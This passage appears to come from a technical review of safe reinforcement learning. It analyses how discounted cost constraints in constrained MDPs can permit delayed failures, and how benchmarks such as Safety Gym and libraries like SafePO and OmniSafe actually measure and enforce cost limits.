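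Imposing the limit in every state can make it impossible to satisfy. A robot that skids on spilled oil, for example, may pass through several states from which a collision is almost certain, and no policy can satisfy a 1% limit in those states. Wagener and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method requires the backup policy to be safe only from the initial states. The agent may occasionally reach a state where even the backup is sure to fail, and their rule stops intervening there because intervention would achieve nothing. They argue that a rule based on the absolute level of danger can be overly conservative in such states.

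But the calculation for a renewed budget needs the limit to hold only on average over the robots that haven't yet failed at the start of each block, not in every state. A few of them may be about to crash, as long as most are not. A designer could test this in simulation by running many copies of the robot for an hour and measuring the discounted cost again from that point. The robot heading for the loading dock would fail this test if checked at any time in its last 45 seconds.

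### A guarantee up to a chosen step

Paternain and colleagues keep the constraint at the start of the run and make it strict enough to cover a chosen period. They don't assume that failure is permanent, so a robot may enter and leave the unsafe set more than once. They constrain the discounted unsafe time, Σ γ^t P(unsafe at step t). Their second theorem shows that if this sum is at most γ^N δ, the robot stays safe up to and including step N with probability at least 1 − δ.

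Every step up to N has a weight of at least γ^N. If the weighted sum is at most γ^N δ, then the expected number of unsafe steps up to N is at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one unsafe step.

For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the limit is about 4.3 × 10^−7, which gives 99% safety for 100 seconds. The limit would be about 10^−159 for an hour and about 10^−3,773 for a day, which is too small to store as a double-precision number. The paper's first theorem, which covers fixed-length tasks without discounting, requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most δ however long the task is, so the extra factor γ^N comes entirely from discounting.

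Even the limit for 100 seconds is hard to check by simulation. A run that is unsafe only at step 500 has a discounted unsafe time of 0.0066, so the average exceeds the limit if more than about one run in 15,000 is like this. The designer must therefore simulate tens of thousands of runs to verify a claim about a 1% risk. Without discounting, a few hundred runs would give a rough answer.

The theorem also requires that at least one policy can satisfy the limit, so it assumes that some policy stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − γ^N(1 − γ)δ. In the 100-second example, a designer who wants 99% safety must therefore assume that some policy has at most a 4.3 × 10^−9 probability of ever becoming unsafe. No such policy exists when the failure hazard never falls below some positive level.

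The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a robot becomes unsafe for one step at a time, with the same small probability at each step. It satisfies the limit if that probability is below 4.3 × 10^−9, even though it will become unsafe eventually. But a probability of 10^−5 per step would give about 99% safety over the 100 seconds, so the discounted condition is more than 2,000 times stricter than necessary for this robot. It must be this strict to cover a robot whose unsafe behaviour all occurs at step 1,000.

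Paternain and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees safety only over a finite window, not for all time. The designer can make this window as long as they like if safe enough policies exist, but each additional 229 steps, about 23 seconds for the warehouse robot, reduces the permitted discounted unsafe time by another factor of ten.

### Discounting in a task of fixed length

A fixed end to the task doesn't always remove the problem. Mestres and colleagues train walking robots and drones in ten-second episodes, and want the probability of any unsafe step in an episode to stay below δ. In their appendix, they give each unsafe step a cost of 1 − δ/n and each safe step a cost of −δ/n, where n is the number of steps in an episode, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which is enough to meet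 the probability requirement. They credit the undiscounted case to Paternain and colleagues.

With discounting, the guarantee becomes weaker. Their fourth proposition gives

P(any unsafe step) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1/n) Σ γ^−k, for k = 0 to n − 1.

The factor κ is the average of the inverse weights, and equals 1 when γ = 1. The worst case is again a policy whose unsafe steps all come at the end, where they have the least weight. The extra probability of failure is δ(κ − 1), and Mestres and colleagues show that it is at most

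δ(n − 1)(1 − γ) / (2γ^(n−1)).

They summarise this as an error of order δT(1 − γ), where T = n − 1 is the last step of the episode. This is accurate if the episode length stays fixed while γ approaches 1, because the denominator then approaches 2, but it is misleading if γ stays fixed and the episode gets longer, because the denominator shrinks exponentially and the error grows accordingly.

The paper's experiments all use γ = 0.99. The humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second, so a 10-second episode has 500 steps, and δ is 0.1. This makes κ about 30 and the bound on the probability of an unsafe episode about 3. The drone makes 100 decisions a second, so its 10-second episode has 1,000 steps, and δ is 0.05. Its κ is about 2,300 and its bound is about 115. Both bounds are uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. By contrast, δT(1 − γ) is about 0.5 for both robots, which looks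 loose but still informative.

With the humanoid's settings, the bound reaches 100% after 361 steps, or 7.2 seconds. At 100 steps it is 17%, still reasonably close to the intended 10%. The difference between the humanoid and the drone comes largely from how often they make decisions, since both have ten-second episodes and the same γ.

The appendix also shows that the intended guarantee holds exactly with γ < 1 if the designer divides the constant δ/n in the cost by κ. The allowance for unsafe steps is then about 30 times smaller for the humanoid and 2,300 times smaller for the drone. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the constraint more conservative.

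They had a practical reason to discount, since γ < 1 combined with a smoother cost, which also rewards the robot for keeping away from the edge of the safe set, performed better in their experiments than the undiscounted version. They acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees are loose and that the trained robots were much safer in practice. On the squatting task, their method had fewer unsafe episodes than Constrained Policy Optimization, and on hardware the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. They measured safety as the share of whole episodes with at least one violation, without any discount.

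## Can a policy meet the constraint by postponing harm?

A policy can meet the constraint by postponing harm if its actions bring reward now and harm later. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1%, the best policy that meets the constraint can be one that is certain to fail after 50 seconds, even when a perfectly safe alternative earns almost as much. In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) object that discounted costs steer the search towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

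### What a delay is worth

Delaying a failure by k steps multiplies its discounted cost by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps per second, halves the cost. The policy can then fail with twice the probability and stay within the same budget, or use the freed budget for another risk that increases reward. Training can produce such a policy without anyone intending it, because the algorithm compares policies by their discounted totals, in which later failures count for less.

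Postponing harm helps the policy only if the reward isn't postponed too. Suppose that cutting a corner earns the robot 1 point and adds a 0.1% risk of collision, both at the same step. If the robot cuts the corner at step 300 instead of step 0, the reward and the risk both shrink to 4.9% of their original weight. The robot still gets the same reward per unit of budget, so it gains nothing by waiting. But if fast driving strains a bearing that seizes 30 seconds later, the reward counts in full while the harm counts at 4.9%.

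This argument assumes that reward and cost have the same discount factor. If the cost has γ = 0.99 and the reward 0.999, the weight of cost relative to reward falls to 40% after 100 steps and to about 0.01% after 1,000, so later risks count for less against the reward. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* studies problems with several discount factors. It proves that if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy follows a fixed rule from a certain step onwards. When the reward has the larger factor and the model is finite, that rule maximises reward and uses cost at most to break ties. If the cost has the larger factor, the agent becomes more cautious over time.

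### Two routes

Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose between two one-way routes. Route A earns 1 point a step but leads to the unguarded edge of a loading dock, where the robot falls at step 500 and earns nothing more. Route B earns 0.9 points a step for ever and has no hazards. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the totals are:

Reward of A: (1 − γ^500)/(1 − γ) = 99.3

Reward of B: 0.9/(1 − γ) = 90

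Failure cost of A: γ^500 = 0.0066

Failure cost of B: 0

Both routes are within the budget and A earns more with discounting, so the constrained optimum is A, which is certain to end in a fall after 50 seconds. Without discounting, B overtakes A's total of 500 points after 56 seconds and reaches 32,400 after an hour.

The limit doesn't affect this choice, because A would also be chosen without it. If the designer replaced the limit with a penalty for failure, subtracted from the reward, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,400 points for B to score higher than A.

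When the edge is closer, route A exceeds the budget. If A earns more than B, the best policy chooses randomly between the routes, taking A as often as the budget allows.

| Step of the fall on route A | Discounted reward of A | Discounted failure cost of A | Share of runs in which the best policy takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.134 | 0% |
| 300 | 95.1 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 400 | 98.2 | 0.018 | 56% |
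| 500 | 99.3 | 0.0066 | 100% |

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticise CMDPs because an optimal policy can mix infrequent catastrophes with overly cautious behaviour and still have an acceptable average. Delay makes the problem worse, since even frequent catastrophes can satisfy the constraint if they come late enough.

Raising γ to 0.999 makes B the better route, but the same problem recurs if the edge is at step 5,000, a little over eight minutes away. Route A then earns 993, compared with 900 for B, and its discounted failure cost is 0.0067.

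The example depends on the choice being irreversible. If the robot could switch to route B at step 499, it would, because switching raises its total from 99.3 to 99.9. But the choice doesn't have to become irreversible at the start. If the last turn-off is at least 230 steps before the edge, continuing on A is worth more than 90 points when the robot reaches the turn-off, so the best policy stays on A.

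Irreversibility matters here only because the fall ends the robot's reward. Suppose instead that a shelf the robot has been overloading collapses on a worker at step 500, and the robot continues to receive 1 point a step. Its discounted reward is then 100 and its discounted failure cost is still 0.0066, so it has no reason to change course, even if it could prevent the collapse up to the last moment.

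### The limit applies only at the start

At step t of route A, the discounted failure cost is γ^(500−t) if discounting restarts from that step. This is just under 0.01 at step 41 and just over it at step 42. For the remaining 458 steps, 92% of the journey, the robot is in a position that would fail the same test. The constraint applies only to the expected total from step 0.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, track the remaining budget during a run, which makes the effect easy to see. Their method adds the remaining budget z to the robot's state and updates it by

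z(next) = (z − c)/γ.

Dividing the remaining budget by γ rescales it to the next step's weights, so an unused budget grows. It starts at 0.01 and passes 1 at step 459, which is enough to allow a failure that is certain to happen. At step 500 it is 1.52. Sootla and colleagues designed the method to enforce the limit in every run, not just on average, but route A would still pass because every run has a discounted cost of 0.0066. The method gives the cost its own discount factor. If the designer set that factor to 0.9999, the fall would have a discounted cost of 0.95 and the method would exclude route A.

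In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and algorithms rely on it when they solve a problem one step at a time. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the principle can fail in a CMDP. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

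The process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between a safer action worth $10 a step and a riskier one worth $20 a step that leads to bad states 10% of the time. The constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%. From the start, the riskier action gives an average of 15%, so the agent has to take the safer one. An agent that began at y could take the riskier one, because 10% is within the limit. The best action at y therefore depends on where the process began.

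Chong and colleagues show that a version of the principle still holds. The policy is still optimal at y if the limit there is 5% instead of 12.5%, because the unlucky branch has used up the rest. Bellman's equation, with a fixed penalty for each unit of harm, also still holds at every state the policy can reach.

In Haviv's example, the principle fails because a single limit covers an average over several branches, so low risk in one branch can offset high risk in another. Discounting isn't the cause, since the example limits a long-run average. Chong and colleagues give a second example, in which a person must limit the expected share of time they spend broke. If winning the lottery is unlikely enough, the best policy after a win is to squander everything, because going broke after such a rare event hardly changes the average.

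Route A benefits from delay in the same way. Under the random ending that discounting implies, the robot has only a 0.66% chance of still running at step 500. The calculation therefore gives very little weight to what happens at the edge, even though a robot on route A always reaches it.

The limit also depends on how the designer chooses the starting states. If each test run begins at a random point along route A's 500 steps, the average failure cost is 0.197, nearly 20 times the budget, and the route fails the test. Varying the starting points therefore takes little extra effort and can detect postponed harm. But averaging over them can also hide danger, since a policy that crashes immediately from 1% of starting points and never from the others has an average cost of exactly the budget of 0.01.

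Haviv proposes requiring the limit to hold in every run. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy can then satisfy it in his example, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states. They suggest imposing limits only on what the agent's decisions can influence. That resolves Haviv's example but not the two-route example, because the robot's only decision is at the start, when the discounted cost of route A is within budget. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) offers another solution to Haviv's example, using a "risk-to-go" that makes the optimal policy consistent over time.

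### Imposing the limit at every step

Whether a limit at every step excludes route A depends on what happens to unused budget. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, carry it forward. They study agents that can't observe their state directly, such as a rover choosing between two cave tunnels. One tunnel offers more reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 5. Half the time, a noisy sensor indicates that the tunnel is probably rocky, and the expected cost is 8. Otherwise it is 2. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal policy enters the tunnel even after a bad reading, although the other tunnel has no rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

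They therefore require the cost so far plus the expected discounted future cost to stay within the original limit after every history. The rover then has to avoid tunnel A after a bad reading. But the remaining budget after each step follows the same rule as in *Sauté RL*, including the division by γ. On route A the robot incurs no cost before the fall, so the requirement at every step reduces to γ^500 ≤ 0.01, which route A satisfies. Carrying the budget forward prevents the agent from offsetting high cost on one branch with low cost on another, but the agent can still postpone harm.

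Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead require that after every history the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from that point on stays below a threshold θ(s) that depends only on the current state s. With a threshold of 0.01 in every safe state, route A violates the limit at step 42, so the robot has to take route B. Unused budget no longer accumulates, so however long the robot has been safe, its chance of failing at the next step can't exceed 0.01/γ, or about 1.01%.

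Reapplying the limit at every step still allows a steady rate of failure. For example, a robot with a constant failure hazard of 1 in 9,901 per step meets the limit each time until it fails, usually within the hour.

The designer also has to decide which states to exempt from the 1% threshold. If the robot incurs its cost of 1 in the failed state, applying the threshold there would disqualify any policy with the slightest chance of failure. Gan and Mandal's thresholds vary by state, so the designer can raise the one for the failed state. States where bad luck has made failure almost certain may need higher thresholds too. But exempting every state from which failure is unavoidable would also exempt all of route A. The exemption should cover only dangers the robot couldn't have avoided by choosing differently earlier.

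The stricter limit makes the optimisation harder. Gan and Mandal give an example in which a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, then moves to a shared third state where a risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in one starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy that looks only at the current state can never take the risky action and earns nothing, whereas one that remembers where it started can take it in half of the runs and earns γ/2. Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

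Allowing memory makes the problem tractable. Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes the set of reward and cost pairs that a policy can achieve from each state while respecting every later limit. The update isn't always a contraction, so discounting doesn't guarantee convergence as it usually does. They start from a set large enough to contain every possible pair and prove that repeated updates shrink it to the correct set. To execute the policy, the agent only has to remember its current target pair, not its whole history.

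With a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size and the required accuracy. But the theoretical version still needs a grid of about 1.6 × 10^15 points for each state to keep the error in a 1% limit below 0.1 percentage points at γ = 0.99. The practical version looks only for the corners of each set, and Gan and Mandal demonstrate it on a problem with four states and five actions. The method also requires a known model of the environment.

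### A goal that the agent never reaches

Discounting can also make an agent postpone a costly but necessary task forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. Each move from position x costs x + 1, so the walk from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step and leaves it in place.

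Without discounting, after 15 steps the total cost of staying at the wall exceeds that of walking to the goal, and it grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and walking to the goal costs 11.4, so the optimal policy is never to leave. The robot could set off at any step, but the comparison is the same each time because the high-cost moves are always in the future.

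Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version. If a robot can reach its goal but can also go round in a cycle, then for some costs and some discount factor, the policy that is optimal under discounting fails to reach the goal. They acknowledge that a careful choice of discount factor can prevent this, and in their example any value above about 0.916 is enough. But finding a safe value requires knowing how long and how costly the path to the goal is. Similarly, for route A the designer would have to know how far away the edge is.

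### When delay gains nothing

Many hazards give a policy little opportunity to postpone harm. If the environment causes failures at a constant rate that the robot can't influence, the policy can't delay them, and the discounted cost depends only on that rate. If the robot can influence the risk but the harm follows almost at once, the delay reduces the discounted cost only slightly. A collision one second after a careless turn still has 90% of the weight of an immediate one. A discounted limit can therefore rank policies correctly for a robot whose main danger is hitting things nearby, even if it permits too many failures over a long deployment.

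The concern is greater for slow processes such as wear, overheating and the gradual overloading of a shelf. For these too, the robot will choose a policy that postpones harm only if it earns more than the safe one. If route B earned 0.995 points a step instead of 0.9, its total would be 99.5 and the robot would choose it over route A even without the constraint.

Ho and colleagues found experimental evidence of a related effect. They tested CGCP, an algorithm for ordinary constrained problems, on six tasks. Its average cost stayed below or close to the limit, but 36% to 75% of runs broke the stricter limit that applies after every history. In a larger version of the cave task, the agent entered the risky tunnel 51% of the time even after observing that it was rocky. Their own algorithm had no violations on any task, though it earned less reward on most of them. CGCP's violations come from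 offsetting unlucky runs with lucky ones, so they don't show that agents postpone harm.

A direct test would train agents with the same budget but different discount factors on a task where harm follows reward after a long delay, and record when each agent first fails. If agents exploit the delay, those with smaller discount factors should fail more often beyond their effective horizon. None of the works discussed here reports such a test, so the support for postponement comes only from the mathematics and from constructed examples like the two routes.

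## What do safe reinforcement learning algorithms and benchmarks actually constrain?

Many safe reinforcement learning papers state a limit on discounted cost, but their code often compares that limit with the undiscounted cost of a whole training episode. Results tables also tend to report undiscounted cost. Discounting still affects training through the estimates that determine which actions the agent learns to avoid.

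### The limit that papers state

Recent definitions mostly keep the standard inequality with its infinite discounted sum. Li and colleagues use it, and so do Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) in *SGPC*, a method for keeping training steady near the limit. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) give it as the usual definition of a CMDP in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. When they derive their own method, they describe γ as the probability that the episode continues, which is the random-end interpretation.

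Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, discounts the reward but sums the cost without a discount over a fixed number of steps, so a near-collision at the last step uses as much of the budget as one at the first.

Summaries of the field can be misleading about whether constraints discount cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) states that most existing work bounds discounted cost, and cites the paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark as an example. That paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), leaves the form of the cost total open in its general definition, but specifies an undiscounted sum over a finite episode for its experiments.

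### A limit of 25

Safety Gym has 18 constrained tasks in which simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. They leave the choice of limit to the designer, but 25 has become a common default. Liu and colleagues use it for eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite that has similar navigation tasks and some in which a walking robot must stay below a speed limit.

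Wagner and colleagues object that a positive threshold like this one confuses the safety requirement with a tuning parameter. The objection seems fair for a threshold of 25, since there is no obvious reason why the tolerable number of steps in a hazardous area should equal the tolerable number above a speed limit.

The meaning of the number depends on the sum to which it applies. If unsafe steps occur at a steady rate and γ = 0.99, the two readings differ by a factor of ten:

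| Reading of the limit | Unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode | Cost per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 as an undiscounted episode cost | 25 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 25 as a discounted budget | 250 | 0.25 | 25 |

At γ = 0.999 the readings would agree for a run that never ends, because the effective horizon would then equal the episode length.

The conversion works only if cost accrues at a steady rate. A robot that is unsafe for 25 steps has a discounted cost of 22.2 if those steps come at the start of an episode and 0.0012 if they come at the end. If a designer replaces the episode limit of 25 with a discounted budget of 2.5, a robot that is safe for 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 would stay within the new budget, even though it far exceeds the old limit.

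### Two measures of cost in one algorithm

The most common algorithms adjust λ, the penalty per unit of cost, during training. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) notes that results depend crucially on λ, which is commonly set through automatic updates. PPO-Lagrangian, a typical example, adds the penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. SafePO, an open-source collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, documents the procedure in *Lagrangian Methods*.

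Each round of training begins by running the current policy and adding up the cost of each episode. The algorithm then compares this undiscounted total with the limit. In the documentation's example, the episode cost is 50 and the limit is 25, so λ rises. With the documented learning rate of 0.035, the first update takes λ from 0.001 to about 0.036.

Discounting enters at the next stage, when the algorithm works out which actions caused the cost. A neural network called the cost critic estimates V_c(s), the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. After each step, the algorithm computes how far the outcome differed from the estimate:

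error = c_t + γ V_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t).

The cost advantage of an action, A_c, measures how much more discounted cost follows from it than from the policy's average behaviour in that state. The standard estimate sums the errors from the action onwards, weighting the error k steps later by (γ × lam_c)^k, where lam_c is a smoothing parameter. SafePO lists γ = 0.99 and lam_c = 0.95, so the weight shrinks by about 6% per step and the weights add up to about 17. Costs further ahead affect the estimate mainly through V_c, which is also discounted. The documentation lists a separate smoothing parameter for cost but only one γ, so reward and cost presumably share it.

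Finally, the policy update uses a combined advantage,

(A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ),

where A_r is the reward advantage. Actions with a high value become more likely. The result is a hybrid: undiscounted episode cost determines the size of the penalty, and discounted cost determines which actions incur it.

The hybrid can handle delayed harm badly even within an episode. Suppose careless loading at step 0 saves time worth 1 point but causes 50 contacts with shelves from step 800 onwards. The episode cost of 50 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. But the discounted cost of those contacts, measured from the moment of loading, is only 0.013. The penalty outweighs the saved time only when λ reaches about 79, whereas 0.02 would be enough without discounting. Long before then, the robot will have become extremely cautious about contacts that follow quickly from its actions. If cutting those contacts brings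 the episode cost below 25, λ stops rising and the careless loading continues.

OmniSafe, another open-source library, follows a similar order. Its PPO-Lagrangian code uses a logged metric called EpCost to update λ before updating the policy and critics. The name doesn't show whether the cost is discounted, but experiments by Liu and colleagues, who built their method and most of their baselines on OmniSafe, help to answer this.

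In Liu and colleagues' equations, λ depends on the discounted critic, with γ = 0.99 and a default limit of 25. Their tables must show undiscounted cost, however, because they include averages as high as 390, and a discounted total can't exceed 100 when the cost per step is 0 or 1. The limit appears to apply to undiscounted cost too, at least for the baselines. On a navigation task, four Lagrangian baselines from OmniSafe had average episode costs of 21 to 27 with a limit of 25, 9 to 16 with a limit of 15, and 3 to 5 with a limit of 5. If λ had depended on discounted cost, a limit of 5 would have allowed about 50 unsafe steps per episode, so it would not have pushed the cost down to 5.

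### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, predicts the effect of each policy change before making it. As Wagner and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the current policy's discounted cost, then predicts a new policy's cost by adding the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. This average weights each state by the discounted share of time the current policy spends there. Among small changes whose predicted cost is within the limit, the method chooses the one with the best predicted reward. If no small change meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as much as it can. The discount factor therefore enters the current cost, the advantage and the state weights.

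Ray and colleagues tested the method against a limit on undiscounted episode cost. They report the network sizes, batch sizes and cost limit, but no discount factor for the critics. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the method's final policies exceeded the limit by 59% of the amount that unconstrained PPO did, compared with 2% to 3% for the two Lagrangian methods. The method's policies also earned 78% of PPO's reward, compared with 24% and 33% for the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors, and note that their result contradicts the earlier comparison by Achiam and colleagues.

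A mismatch between a discounted prediction and an undiscounted limit would be one such error, although the experiments don't isolate it. Lagrangian methods can compensate for a mismatch because the multiplier λ keeps rising while the measured cost exceeds the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so repeated prediction errors don't build up into a correction.

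### The missing weight on later states

Practical algorithms also depart from the stated objective in how they weight states. The exact gradient of the discounted cost, which is the direction of change that increases it fastest, is

E[Σ γ^t A_c(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)].

The last factor is the change in the policy that makes action a_t more likely. Discounting appears twice, once inside A_c and once as the weight γ^t on the state at step t. Many implementations keep only the first. Liu and colleagues, for example, average their policy update over states drawn from stored experience, without weighting each state by the step at which it occurred. SafePO's formula for the combined advantage has no such weight either.

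The exact policy gradient weights step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99 this weight is 0.0066 at step 500, so the exact gradient would hardly train the policy's behaviour in the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Dropping the weight avoids this problem, but the resulting update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted cost or of any other function.

A small example proves this. Suppose the robot enters a narrow aisle with probability p at its first step and, if it does, clips a shelf with probability q at the next. The discounted cost is γpq, and its derivatives with respect to p and q are γq and γp. Without the weight on the second state, the update uses γq and p instead. For any smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so differentiating the first term by q and the second by p should give the same result. They give γ and 1, so no function has these derivatives unless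 γ = 1.

The difference is only 1% when the decisions are one step apart. If 300 steps separate them, the update uses 0.049q for the choice to enter the aisle and p for the careless turn inside it, whereas the undiscounted derivatives would be q and p. Dropping the weight therefore gives late decisions their full importance, but early decisions with late consequences still count for a twentieth of what they should. The robot on the route to the loading dock would learn to brake near the edge, if braking were possible there, but would learn little about the turn that committed it to the route.

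The missing weight can also change the limit itself. In the equations of Liu and colleagues, the constraint concerns the starting states, but the update for λ averages the critic over stored states from all stages of an episode. In this average, the cost at step t appears in the estimate for step t, in the estimate for the step before with weight γ, and so on back to the start. Its total weight is

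1 + γ + ... + γ^t = (1 − γ^(t+1)) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this weight is 1 for the first step, 63 for the hundredth and close to 100 after the first few hundred. Late costs therefore count more than early ones, the opposite of what the stated constraint implies. Over a long run, the average critic value approaches 100 times the cost per step, so limiting it effectively limits the long-run cost rate. This holds only if the critic is accurate and the stored states come from the current policy, but a replay buffer also contains states from older policies.

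### The reset as a second assumed end

Once the limit applies to undiscounted episode cost, the relevant horizon is the episode length. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, ten times the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. On the route that ends in a fall at step 500, the failure cost is now 1 in every run instead of 0.0066, so a 1% limit excludes the route. But if the robot reached the edge at step 1,200, after the episode ends, the measured cost would be zero whatever the value of γ.

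Besides hiding late events, a reset erases conditions that build up over time. Ray and colleagues rearrange the layout at the start of every episode so that agents learn general behaviour rather than memorise one course. This tests whether an agent can cope with new surroundings, but nothing carries over between episodes. If a motor overheats after 20 minutes of continuous driving, an agent whose episodes are shorter than that and always start with a cold motor never experiences overheating. More training doesn't help, because it only adds more episodes of the same length. Liu and colleagues train on some tasks for a million steps, which at full episode length amounts to a thousand separate experiences of the first 1,000 steps.

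Wagner and colleagues consider a positive limit on discounted cost appropriate for wear and resource use, where occasional cost is acceptable. But these are the harms that resets are most likely to hide. A penalty for each unit of wear can still work if the designer knows how much damage each unit will eventually cause. If the agent has to discover this damage itself, some episodes must start with worn parts or a low battery.

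The estimated cost also depends on how the algorithm treats the last step. If it sets all cost after the reset to zero, a dangerous manoeuvre just before the cut-off looks harmless. It can instead add the critic's estimate for the final state, as if the robot had carried on, but the critic has learned only from states that the robot can reach within 1,000 steps of a reset.

A fixed end also affects undiscounted budgets. Tomashevskiy adds a runtime filter that blocks an action if its cost exceeds the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. Suppose the budget is 25 for 1,000 steps and every unsafe action costs 1. The threshold starts at 0.025, so the filter blocks every unsafe action. If the robot incurs no cost, the threshold reaches 1 with 25 steps left, and the filter then allows unsafe actions. The actual filter is more cautious, because it tightens the threshold in dense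 or changing traffic and uses a cost that rises gradually as vehicles get closer. Still, a machine that runs indefinitely has no final steps in which to use its leftover budget.

### Which results are long-run rates?

The works compared here differ in what they state, what they use during training and what they report:

| Work | Stated limit | Cost used in training to enforce the limit | Reported safety measure |
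|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode | Episode cost, with cost estimates for the policy update | Average episode cost, and cost per step over all of training |
| Liu and colleagues | Infinite discounted cost | Discounted critic in the equations; undiscounted episode cost in the baselines, judging by their results | Undiscounted episode cost |
| Tomashevskiy | Undiscounted cost over a fixed horizon | None; the filter acts on a trained policy at run time | Collision rate, closeness to other vehicles |

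The average episode cost of a final policy is the easiest figure to convert into a long-run rate. In Safety Gym's goal tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, the rest of the layout stays the same and nothing wears out. If the average cost is 25 over a 1,000-step episode, it is therefore reasonable to estimate that a robot that keeps running will be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. This estimate could be wrong if robots sometimes get stuck against an obstacle late in an episode, which a few much longer test runs would reveal.

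The conversion also requires the true episode length. All of Safety Gym's episodes last 1,000 steps, but Liu and colleagues give 1,000 as a maximum. If a walking robot falls and the episode ends after 100 steps, 10 of them unsafe, its episode cost of 10 is well below a limit of 25. But its cost rate is 0.1 per step, four times the 0.025 that the limit implies over 1,000 steps.

Ray and colleagues also report a cost rate directly, but it covers all of training, including the early period when the agent is untrained. They recommend it as a measure of how much harm the learning process causes, and it suits that purpose. It doesn't estimate how often the finished policy will do something unsafe, because a policy with frequent violations early in training and none later can have the same training-wide rate as one that never improves.

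Even a correct long-run rate is a poor guide to severity. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise the expected-cost measure for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. A robot that brushes a hazard 25 separate times, for one step each, would score 1, and a robot that stays inside a hazard for 25 steps would score 25, although both have an episode cost of 25.

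One-off failures are the hardest to infer from these benchmarks. Safety Gym's episodes continue after an unsafe step, so an average cost doesn't show how many episodes had a violation. A reported cost of zero is more informative but doesn't establish that the long-run violation rate is zero. On two walking tasks, one version of Liu and colleagues' method had an average cost of 0.0 over 100 test episodes for each of five trained policies. Even if a policy had no unsafe step in its 100 episodes, its long-run violation rate could be as high as 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. A warehouse robot with a 3% chance of a fatal collision in each 100-second episode would have a 67% chance of one within an hour.

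## Does a limit on long-run average cost do better?

A limit on long-run average cost does better than a discounted limit when harm recurs and the robot recovers from it, because every hour of a long deployment counts equally. It does worse when harm comes early, and it offers no protection against a failure that can happen only once.

### The constraint and the case for it

The average cost of a policy is its expected cost per step over an ever longer run:

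J_c(π) = lim (1/N) E[c_0 + c_1 + ... + c_{N−1}] as N → ∞.

The constraint is J_c(π) ≤ l, where l is the permitted average cost per step. If the warehouse robot may touch something on 2.5% of its steps, l is 0.025, and the designer doesn't need to choose a discount factor or an episode length. For some policies the running average never settles, so Agnihotri's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, uses the limit superior, the highest level that the running average keeps returning to.

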